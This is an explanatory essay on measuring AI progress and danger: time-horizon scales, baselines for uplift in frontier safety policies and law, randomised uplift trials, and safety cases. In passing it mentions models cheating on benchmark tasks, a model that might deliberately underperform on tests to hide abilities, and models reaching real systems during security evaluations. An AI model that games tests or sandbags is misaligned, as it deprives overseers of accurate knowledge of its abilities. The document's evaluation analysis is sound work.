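The curve may also be the wrong shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take humans longer are barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's scale will make models appear to improve unusually fast while their horizons are between 2 and 30 minutes.

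### What makes a task hard for AI, apart from its length

GPT-5 always solves some tasks that take humans two hours and never solves others, so a model's success depends on more than how long a task takes a human. People have suggested that current agents do best where they can easily check their own work, improve a solution step by step, or combine methods they already know.

A 2026 analysis of METR's data tested these ideas. It used GPT-5.4 to inspect each task's environment and rate the task on about 25 yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent can see its exact score before submitting and whether the task needs a new idea. It then compared these ratings with how far the success rates of four models (two versions of Claude Opus and two of GPT-5) were above or below the fitted curve. If easy checking helps, tasks that allow it should be easier for the models than their length suggests.

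None of the three features the analyst had named in advance as the most promising had a clear effect, and one pointed in the wrong direction. Among the others, only the feature for tasks that need nothing beyond known approaches was statistically significant, and it was barely significant on just one of three measures.

The analyst still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of task than others, and attributes the result to the data. Every task in the set is a software task that a program can grade, so the set contains little of the variation that people have in mind. GPT-5.4's ratings may be wrong, and the models score zero when they cheat, even on tasks they could have solved honestly. The result is weak evidence against the popular explanations, but it does mean that nobody yet has a tested formula for adjusting a time horizon when the mix of tasks changes, the way the company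 with the repair agent could reweight its clear and vague bugs.

Outside this set of tasks, the gap can be large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from the ECI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation may explain part of this gap. According to Epoch AI, the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon were highly correlated before METR's tasks became saturated, and Naam had to assume that this continued. Critics also pointed out that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible. But only a very large error could explain a factor of 33, and METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

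### Whether any scale has equal units

In August 2026, the researcher Gregory Lewis argued that none of these measures can show how much AI has improved, because none has units of equal size. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at 10 degrees as at 80. To show that AI capability is speeding up, a measure would need units that represent as much improvement at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

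Benchmark scores don't show how much more capable one model is than another. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4. The intervals on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depend on the curve that Epoch AI chose. Under its formula, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark is one unit, and so is a rise from 73% to 88%. Another curve might fit the scores equally well but space the models differently.

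The time horizon seems the best candidate for comparing models released at different times because it has a real zero and a familiar unit, but Gregory Lewis objects to treating the hours as amounts of capability. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719, an increase of 426 minutes. If minutes measured capability, the two and a half months between the models would have brought more progress than the entire history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Counting doublings from a one-minute task is more believable, and puts Opus 4.5 at 8.2 and Opus 4.6 at 9.5. But on that scale the exponential curve becomes roughly a straight line, and the data don't show which scale is right.

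He suspects that time horizons grow exponentially mostly because of how the time people need rises with difficulty. A task takes someone much longer as it approaches the limit of their ability. A problem that takes a doctoral student an hour might take a keen amateur several weeks with a textbook, yet few people would call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves steadily will have an exponentially growing time horizon.

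He also offers an explanation for the apparent speed-up in progress in 2024 on both the ECI and the time horizon. Around then, new reasoning models arrived together with many new reasoning benchmarks, which separate models more sharply than the old ones did. METR's scale similarly combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. Both measures might therefore show a speed-up even if models had improved at a constant rate. Epoch AI had looked for the same speed-up in three other datasets and found it in two. The exception was WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply. This fits his explanation, although he admits the evidence is far from conclusive.

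One defense of time horizons is that they can be useful without measuring capability. Employers pay for hours of work, and an agent that can finish a week-long job is worth more to them than one that can finish a day-long job. METR's claim about growth is also about hours. It found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, and this holds for the hours whether or not they measure ability. Gregory Lewis replies that an eight-hour horizon doesn't translate into a day's useful work either.

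Epoch AI hopes to connect its index to money, perhaps by finding how much revenue an extra point brings a developer. Economic measures are arguably the least bad option, since a dollar means the same thing at every level of ability. But revenue depends on more than ability, including prices, competition and how quickly customers change their habits.

The most hopeful precedent for comparing models released at different times is the history of the thermometer. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different readings, and scientists arrived at a proper temperature scale only after many rounds of improving the instruments and the theory together. AI researchers might develop a capability scale the same way, but they don't yet have reference points as dependable as the freezing and boiling points of water.

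His argument holds for phrases such as "twice as capable", which no existing measure can support. It applies much less to claims stated in a test's own terms, such as "Agents now match professionals on 41% of these projects, up from 2.5%", because these don't require a unit of capability.

### When order and rate can be trusted

The ranking of two models usually stays the same when the scale changes, because any reasonable scale assigns the higher number to the model that does better. The ranking still depends on the setting. In the company's table, the new model scores higher in both harnesses, so the company can say that it is better at these bugs without naming a harness. If the new model had scored 64 in the new harness, below the old model's 68, the company could rank the models only within each harness.

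Saturation can make even the order of two models doubtful. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 began at 5.3 hours, only slightly above the estimate of just under five hours for Opus 4.5. The order was almost certainly right, but METR's tasks were no longer a good way to establish it.

To estimate a rate of progress, the evaluator must also assume that a given gap in scores represents the same difference in capability early and late in the period, and that harnesses, budgets and leaks didn't change the scores at an uneven pace. A claim that progress has doubled in speed is more believable if it holds on several scales that share few tests, and if the old models have been rerun in current harnesses. Without those reruns, a year of rapid improvement in harnesses will look like faster progress in the models.

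Evaluators already make decisions that depend on how fast capabilities grow. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extrapolated the time horizon aggressively over the next six months and judged that further development would pose a low risk if trends held, though it couldn't rule out a sudden break in the trend. Over six months, time horizons grow by a factor of 1.8 if they double every seven months, and by a factor of 3.2 if they double every 3.6 months. Such a judgement is only as reliable as the growth rate it assumes, so it is safer to check it against the fastest rate the data allow.

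A rate of improvement measured on one kind of work may not hold for another. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. A manager who planned next year's staffing from METR's doubling time could be badly wrong, even if METR had measured it perfectly.

It is hard to report a rate of progress for work that depends on judgement. In one of METR's new tasks, models design an evaluation and METR's researchers grade it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful, although the grade for newer models such as Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades rank the models but don't show how far apart they are or when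 one will produce a design that METR would use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

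## Choosing the baseline for claims about added danger

Ranking two models shows which one is better, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much more harm people could do with it than without it. Evaluators call this difference uplift. They measure it by giving the same task to two similar groups, one with the model and one without:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with the baseline.

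Uplift compares the success rates of people with and without the model, and both rates depend on the setting. The evaluator has to decide what the group without the model may use, which could be a search engine as it was in 2021 or last month's best chatbot. Even a perfect context-free measure of the model would leave that group's success rate unknown.

Companies and lawmakers use three kinds of baseline. A fixed baseline is the tools available in a named year. A current baseline is whatever people could get today if the model being evaluated didn't exist, including other companies' models. A frontier baseline is the most advanced models at the time. Current and frontier baselines change as AI improves.

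### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a dangerous task with the tools of 2021. A developer then releases five models, each adding 6 percentage points to the success rate. Its policy requires strong safeguards for any model with an uplift of at least 10 percentage points. Free models without safeguards are always two releases behind the developer's latest.

| Release | Success rate | Uplift over 2021 tools | Uplift over free models | Uplift over the best earlier model |
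|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 17% | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 23% | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 29% | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 35% | 30 | 12 | 6 |

With the fixed baseline, the second release crosses the threshold. With the best earlier model as the baseline, no release crosses it, although novices now succeed seven times as often as at the start. The current baseline gives a steady 12 points, but only because the free models stay two releases behind. If they were one release behind, every figure in this column would also be 6.

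Every 6 in the last column is correct, but nobody adds them up. The same problem can arise if five different companies take turns overtaking one another by 6 points, because each can truthfully say that its own model added little.

A fixed baseline has the opposite fault of attributing to a new model help that people can already get elsewhere. Suppose the 35% model is now free to download, and another company wants to sell a small, cheap model with which novices succeed 20% of the time. Compared with the 2021 baseline, the small model has an uplift of 15 points and needs strong safeguards. But anyone planning harm would use the free model, so the safeguards would mostly inconvenience the small model's honest customers.

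The fixed baseline measures how much more dangerous the world has become since 2021, and the current baseline measures what withholding one model would achieve. An evaluator can serve both purposes by publishing all three success rates (35% with the new model, 23% with the best free one and 5% with the tools of 2021) so that readers can calculate either difference.

Researchers often report uplift as a ratio, but the underlying success rates are also needed to work out how many more attempts would succeed. If 200 people attempt the task in a year, a fourfold uplift from 1% to 4% produces 6 more successes, while a 1.2-fold uplift from 50% to 60% produces 20.

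### OpenAI's fixed years

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical, and requires safeguards at each. A model is High for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to 2021 tools. This baseline predates ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. OpenAI doesn't put a number on "meaningful", which leaves more room for judgement than the 10-point threshold in the example.

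OpenAI's rules for choosing which dangers to track also mention 2021, but only as an example. This lets OpenAI choose another year, whereas the High threshold names 2021 outright. Under the rules, a danger has to be "net new", meaning that people can't currently bring it about with existing tools ("e.g., available as of 2021") and without frontier AI. "Currently" and "2021" can conflict. If a laboratory service unrelated to chatbots became much cheaper in 2023, the harm it made possible would be new compared with 2021 but not compared with today.

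OpenAI uses 2024 as its baseline for AI that speeds up AI research. A model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model can become Critical by cutting the time needed for a generation of improvement to a fifth of what it was in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement like the one from its o1 model to o3 taking four weeks.

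The fixed year matters a great deal for a threshold of this kind. If the rate of progress doubled every year after 2024, it would pass the fivefold mark in the third year, when it reached eight times the 2024 rate. Comparing each year with the one before would show a factor of two every time and miss the threshold. However, 2024 isn't a baseline without AI, since programmers were already using AI tools by then.

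OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds don't specify a baseline year. A model is rated High if, among other things, it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. This criterion is closer to a measure of generic capability, and an evaluator can test it without recruiting a control group to work without the model. It still depends on the date, because what counts as reasonably hardened will change as defenders improve their networks.

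OpenAI considers other companies' models only when deciding which safeguards are sufficient. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards. It must first confirm what the rival has done, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) described this as a willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower than that suggests because it allows OpenAI to change the safeguards but not the model's rating.

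This is a reasonable way to combine the two baselines. The rating measures the total rise in danger since 2021, while OpenAI can base its safeguards on marginal risk, the risk that one more release adds to what is already out there. The weak point is the promise to stay more protective than the rival. If the rival's safeguards stopped 50% of harmful requests, OpenAI could weaken its own from stopping 99% to stopping 60% and still keep the promise, while letting through 40 times as many harmful requests as before. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

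OpenAI has announced several changes to its safety rules in 2026, but none to these baselines. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company considered the framework out of date. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises to "evolve" it and covers monitoring, alignment and security. In September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. In November, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*.

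A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. It keeps the 2021 baseline for the second of its three biological and chemical tiers, but the first tier is for models that offer minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", with no year given. A model could fit both tiers if it adds little to what a search engine finds today but a great deal to what a novice could do in 2021. The document doesn't explain which baseline applies in that case, though the cautious reading is to apply the higher tier.

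### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) indicates a baseline for new kinds of weapon but not for known chemical and biological weapons. For known weapons, the threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. For new kinds, the threshold is whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote explains "otherwise" as, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

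OpenAI's baseline and this one are two years apart, which could change a result. If the first release in the table came out in 2023, a 2023 baseline would be 11% instead of 5%, and the third release, not the second, would be the first to cross the 10-point threshold.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic changed the policy to separate what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It says this hasn't happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

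The argument is sound for a single company's choice. But every company in the example with five competitors could make the same argument, and if they all acted on it, success would still reach 35%. Anthropic recognises this as a collective action problem and would prefer outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all leading developers. Until that happens, somebody has to keep measuring the total danger, or nobody will notice when the individual increases add up to an unacceptable level.

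Google's baseline for biological and similar weapons is a world without generative AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes version 3.0 of Google's framework, whose definition covers models that help people with low to medium resources cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This baseline differs slightly from a fixed year, because search engines and laboratory equipment can keep improving in a world without generative AI.

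In the next version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google considers marginal risk after a model has reached a dangerous level. When it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it looks at what other public models can do and how well protected they are. If they are equally capable and poorly protected, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. Google leaves other companies' models out of the corresponding list of considerations for AI that speeds up AI research. That makes sense if the main danger is a company losing control of its own research, since a rival's release doesn't reduce that danger.

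The version of Meta's policy that METR compared in December 2025 defined its thresholds by how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. This wording refers to frontier AI as a class, so a company can't argue that its model enables nothing uniquely because a rival sells an equally good frontier model. The baseline can still move, because a model that was at the frontier last year may not count as frontier AI this year, and the help it gives would then be part of the baseline.

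| Company | Baseline for the dangerous level | Where other companies' models count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools of 2021 for biology, researchers in 2024 for AI research | Choosing safeguards |
| Anthropic | AI models of 2023 for new weapons, a past rate of progress for AI research | Deciding which industry-wide measures to commit to |
| Google | A world without generative AI for weapons | Accepting the remaining risk of misuse |
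| Meta | A world without frontier AI | Possibly once they are no longer at the frontier |

One company's result therefore can't be interpreted on another's scale. "Below our threshold" might mean that a model adds little danger compared with the tools of 2021, or compared with a 2023 chatbot. Companies should state the baseline next to the rating, just as indexed results are reported with their harness.

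### Baselines in law

The EU AI Act uses both a moving baseline and a fixed threshold. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Regulators presume a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

Over time, the compute threshold matches the definition less well. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations was among the most advanced in 2023 but is far behind today, so it no longer fits the definition even though it is still above the threshold. A newer model trained more efficiently, with half the threshold amount, could be stronger and not be covered by the presumption. The Act partly allows for this. The European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it, and the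 developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

A frontier baseline is a poor guide to how much danger a model poses, whatever number the definition uses, because a model doesn't become less dangerous when someone releases a stronger one. If novices succeed at a dangerous task 35% of the time with this year's best model, they will succeed about as often with it next year, when it may no longer be among the most advanced. The baseline is still useful for deciding which models regulators should examine first, since new dangers are most likely to appear in the most advanced ones.

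The EU's Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, asks them to define measurable tiers of risk based mainly on capabilities. As METR notes, at least one tier must be above what the model has reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier has to add another. This extends the scale without moving its starting point, so the total rise in danger stays visible.

California's SB 53 uses a different baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A company can therefore cite a textbook, but not another company's chatbot, to show that its model adds nothing. This prevents the step-by-step problem for information, but it also leaves a developer answerable for help that a free model already gives.

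### Anthropic's progress compared with its own past

Anthropic's threshold for AI research uses the company's own past rate of progress as the baseline. The company considers the threshold met if, among other possibilities, it observes or expects progress at double the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

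"Double" means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on this threshold. Its central estimate is that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. On Anthropic's internal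 version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's scores for the earlier period were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

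METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the extra 0.9 divides in that proportion, AI contributes about 0.7, and progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. These figures depend on METR's guess, and readers can't check the reasoning behind it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

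The estimate is close enough to two that the choice of baseline could decide whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. If AI was already speeding up research in mid-2025, the earlier rate overstates progress without AI, and the true acceleration is greater than METR's figure. If Anthropic's early scores were too low, the true acceleration could be smaller.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the progress it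 expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

News reports abbreviated the comparison. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the company as working about twice as fast as a year ago, which was a fair summary in November 2026. If Anthropic keeps the same pace until November 2027, it will be working no faster than a year earlier, but still twice as fast as in METR's baseline period. Under a policy that compared each year with the last, the acceleration would appear to have stopped, even though Anthropic would still be making as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the baseline pace.

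The size of the required speed-up also matters. A company progressing at twice its old rate meets Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration but is well short of the fivefold speed-up that OpenAI's Critical threshold requires.

### From faster progress to faster people

A doubling of progress doesn't mean that researchers work twice as fast. Cotra estimates that they must have sped up much more than that, and her reasoning goes in steps:

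1. Capabilities grow through more computing power for training and through better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
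3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more. Her rough figure for today is 10 times.

Each step relies on a simple economic model, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to her figure.

These multiples need a baseline too. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one for an earlier, smaller claim. A fourfold speed-up means the company would be indifferent between its present situation and having technical staff who had no AI but did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. According to the article, it was very unlikely that Anthropic's models were helping that much at the time.

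The question is hard for staff to answer when stated this way, because they have to imagine doing their present job without tools they use all day. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the wording and the coarse questions, and cited its own research on how badly people judge such things. The agreement between Cotra's figure and the staff's is therefore weaker support than it appears.

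### What randomised trials have found

A trial lets the evaluator measure the baseline rather than imagine it, because participants are randomly assigned to work with or without the model. Two biology trials published in 2026 gave very different results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports on 153 novices who attempted laboratory tasks in the summer of 2025. Of the 77 with access to language models, 4 completed the core series of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold rise in success on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

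*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested novices on computer-based biology tasks instead. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four problem sets with expert results, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

Both trials had much the same baseline, so it can't explain the gap. More likely, models can more easily help people answer questions about laboratory work than do the work by hand. The laboratory trial is better evidence about physical tasks. The 95% confidence interval for its main result runs from about 10 points worse with the models to 7 points better, so the improvement in that setting would not have crossed a 10-point threshold like the one in the example.

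That conclusion applies to people with a few weeks' practice and to models from mid-2025, which are now far behind current ones. In the computer trial, the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so uplift could grow as people learn to use existing models better.

METR's early 2025 trial with software developers had a stricter baseline, because the same people worked both with and without AI. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them 20% faster. This is a strong reason to distrust staff surveys, although people could have become better judges as the tools improved.

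### When few people will work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* reported that METR could no longer trust the method. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), while new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

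Those figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to persuade people to take part. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much.

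Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for 50 of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer keeps 40 of the tasks AI speeds up out of the trial, it will include only 10 of those and the 50 others, and the measured saving will fall to about 8%. As AI becomes more useful, people will keep more of these tasks out, so a trial could show a small and steady uplift while the real one grows.

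People in the group without AI may also use it secretly. In the earlier example, novices succeed 35% of the time with the fifth release and 5% without it. If 20% of the comparison group uses the model anyway, that group's success rate rises to 11%, and the measured uplift falls from 30 points to 24. Search engines that put AI answers above their results can also reduce the measured uplift, even when people are trying to follow the rules.

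Taking AI away from people doesn't recreate 2021 either. An engineer who took 240 minutes to fix a bug in 2021 might now need 300 without AI, through lack of practice, and 120 with it. AI then saves 60% of the time compared with working without it today, but only 50% compared with 2021. Using today's engineer without AI as the baseline therefore makes the uplift look too large. This partly offsets the other errors, but we can't count on them cancelling out.

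Higher pay would bring back some of the missing people and tasks. Evaluators can also record everything a developer plans to do, then randomly allow or forbid AI for whole weeks instead of single tasks, so that nobody can hold back a task after learning that AI is off limits. For dangerous tasks, evaluators can recruit novices who have used AI very little, though such people are becoming rarer and may differ from other novices in other ways.

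Evaluators could also reuse an old comparison group. The 76 people in the laboratory trial who had only the internet could serve as the baseline for a new model if the tasks, time allowed and kind of participant stay the same. If 15 of 76 new participants (about 20%) succeeded with a newer model, the uplift over the old group would be 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 24. That would be good evidence of some uplift but would leave open whether it exceeds 10 points.

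Evaluators could instead keep an old model as the baseline. People who refuse to work without any AI may agree to work with a model from 2024, and anyone who has its weights can run it for years. If the old model added 12 points to what people could do without AI in a 2025 trial, and the latest model adds 8 points more than the old one in a new trial, the latest model's total gain over no AI is 20 points. If each result has a margin of error of 8 points, the margin on the total is about 11. The total also assumes that the old model would still add 12 points for the people in the new trial, which gets harder to check each year.

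## Writing a safety claim and knowing when it lapses

A trial measures uplift for particular people and tools in a particular year, but the model it tested may stay in use long afterwards. A company that relies on the result should write down why it thinks the model is safe and what has to stay true for it to remain safe. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and rail call such a document a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for thinking a system safe enough in the setting where people will use it.

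In a safety case, the developer sets an objective, such as keeping the risk of a fatal accident below some figure, and argues from evidence that the system meets it. The developer also states the conditions under which the argument holds. The system counts as unsafe until the argument succeeds, so the developer must explain why the test results show that the system is safe enough, not just list the tests completed. Industries turned to safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s raised doubts about relying on fixed design rules. Critics object that safety cases create false confidence, because good ones are hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence on how well they work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

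### The inability argument

The simplest safety case rests on an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if someone tried to make it. The developer lists the abilities the harm would require, sets a limit for each and tests whether the model stays below it. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the annual chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million.

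Test runs alone could never establish this. If 1,000 people a year tried to use the model for such an attack, the chance of success per attempt would have to be below about 1 in 10 billion. Evaluators who see no successes in 300 runs can conclude only that the success rate is probably below 1.2%. The developer has to support the rest of the claim by argument, for example by showing that an attacker would also need a laboratory, rare materials and practical skills that the model can't supply.

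Once a model exceeds the limits, the developer needs a different argument, which might be that safeguards prevent the harm, that the model reliably behaves well even where it could do damage, or that other AI systems have checked it. Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to come first and to stop working as models improved. For the strongest models, this has already happened in cybersecurity. OpenAI rates Astra Critical, and after AISI's December results on a hardened network, nobody could plausibly argue that such a model is unable to attack one. Developers can still use inability arguments for weaker models, for some other harms and for deployments that give a model very few permissions.

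### From failed tests to safe deployment

Developers often leave out several premises between "the model failed our tests" and "the model is safe to deploy". Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identify three for a model that already exists:

1. The evaluators have thought of every way the model could cause serious harm.
2. A model that fails the test tasks can't do the dangerous task either.
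3. The evaluators drew out the model's abilities well enough. For misuse, this means at least as well as an attacker could.

All three have to be true. An evaluator who is 90% sure of each, and whose errors are independent, should be only 73% sure of the conclusion.

The premise about test tasks is easy to get wrong. A model that can't find new software flaws may still get into a network with an exposed password. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

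Developers also use tests to decide whether they can safely train a stronger model. This requires assuming that a milder ability will appear first, early enough for them to act on the warning. If a developer tests each time its training compute has quadrupled, but the dangerous ability needs only three times as much compute as the milder one, both could appear between two tests. Barnett and Thiergart knew of no method for predicting how much compute separates the two abilities. They want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. Without adequate justification, they would still accept a test as evidence of danger but not as evidence of safety.

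Their second paper, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argues that tests of behaviour show the least a model can do but never the most. They consider misuse easier to assess, because evaluators only have to do better than attackers. Evaluators have an advantage because they can use a version of the model without safety training, or train it further on the dangerous task, but they lose this advantage if attackers obtain the weights. No such comparison is available for a model acting on its own, which might deliberately do badly in tests or use abilities that nobody had managed to draw out.

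Practice has moved towards Barnett and Thiergart's view since 2024. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound, and the company has treated some models as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had. Barnett and Thiergart also thought later models might depend less on their harnesses, which would make elicitation easier. The evidence is mixed. The harness made little difference in METR's comparison but a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

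### Changes that break a claim while the weights stay the same

In the notation used earlier, an inability claim means that S\*(M, E) < r for every setting E in some range. The model's weights may stay the same for years while people change E.

New tools and permissions are the most obvious changes that can make a safety claim lapse. Tarnbrook, the invented company that makes appointment software for clinics, runs its repair agent on a sealed copy of its code. If an engineer gives the agent a login for the live database so it can reproduce bugs, the claim that it can't reach patients' records is no longer true.

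Better elicitation can invalidate a safety claim even if the product hasn't changed. In one 2024 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory faults. Barnett and Thiergart report that with a new harness, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when given several attempts. A safety claim based on the 5% result would have badly understated what the model could do.

As computing gets cheaper, more people can afford expensive attacks. If an attack costs $50,000 in model use today and prices halve every six months, it will cost less than $800 in three years. A claim that only governments could pay for it would lapse long before then.

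Two models can also complete a task together that neither could complete alone. If an attack has eight steps, and one model can do only the first five and another only the last three, each would pass an inability test, but an attacker with both could complete the attack. Testing every pair among 20 models would take 190 tests, so testing each new model alongside the best freely available ones is more practical.

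Models can also learn during use. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model with most of the skills for a dangerous task might learn the rest from material it reads. After three months, a repair agent that keeps notes between bugs could have a description of the company's whole network and a password that an engineer once pasted into a bug report.

Changes in defences and institutions can make a model more or less dangerous. Suppose a model can break into 30% of a country's hospitals, always through the same flaw in their login software. If nine in ten of those hospitals install a fix, the figure falls to 3%. Even if attackers then try five times as often, the number of break-ins will be half what it was. Similarly, a model that helps people design dangerous DNA sequences becomes less useful to them if companies that sell synthetic DNA begin checking every order. The first model becomes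 more dangerous if hospitals dismiss the staff who watch their networks at night, and the second does if the DNA companies stop checking.

A finding that a model is too dangerous to release should therefore have lapse conditions too. Otherwise, a developer might keep restrictions long after better defences have made them unnecessary.

### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

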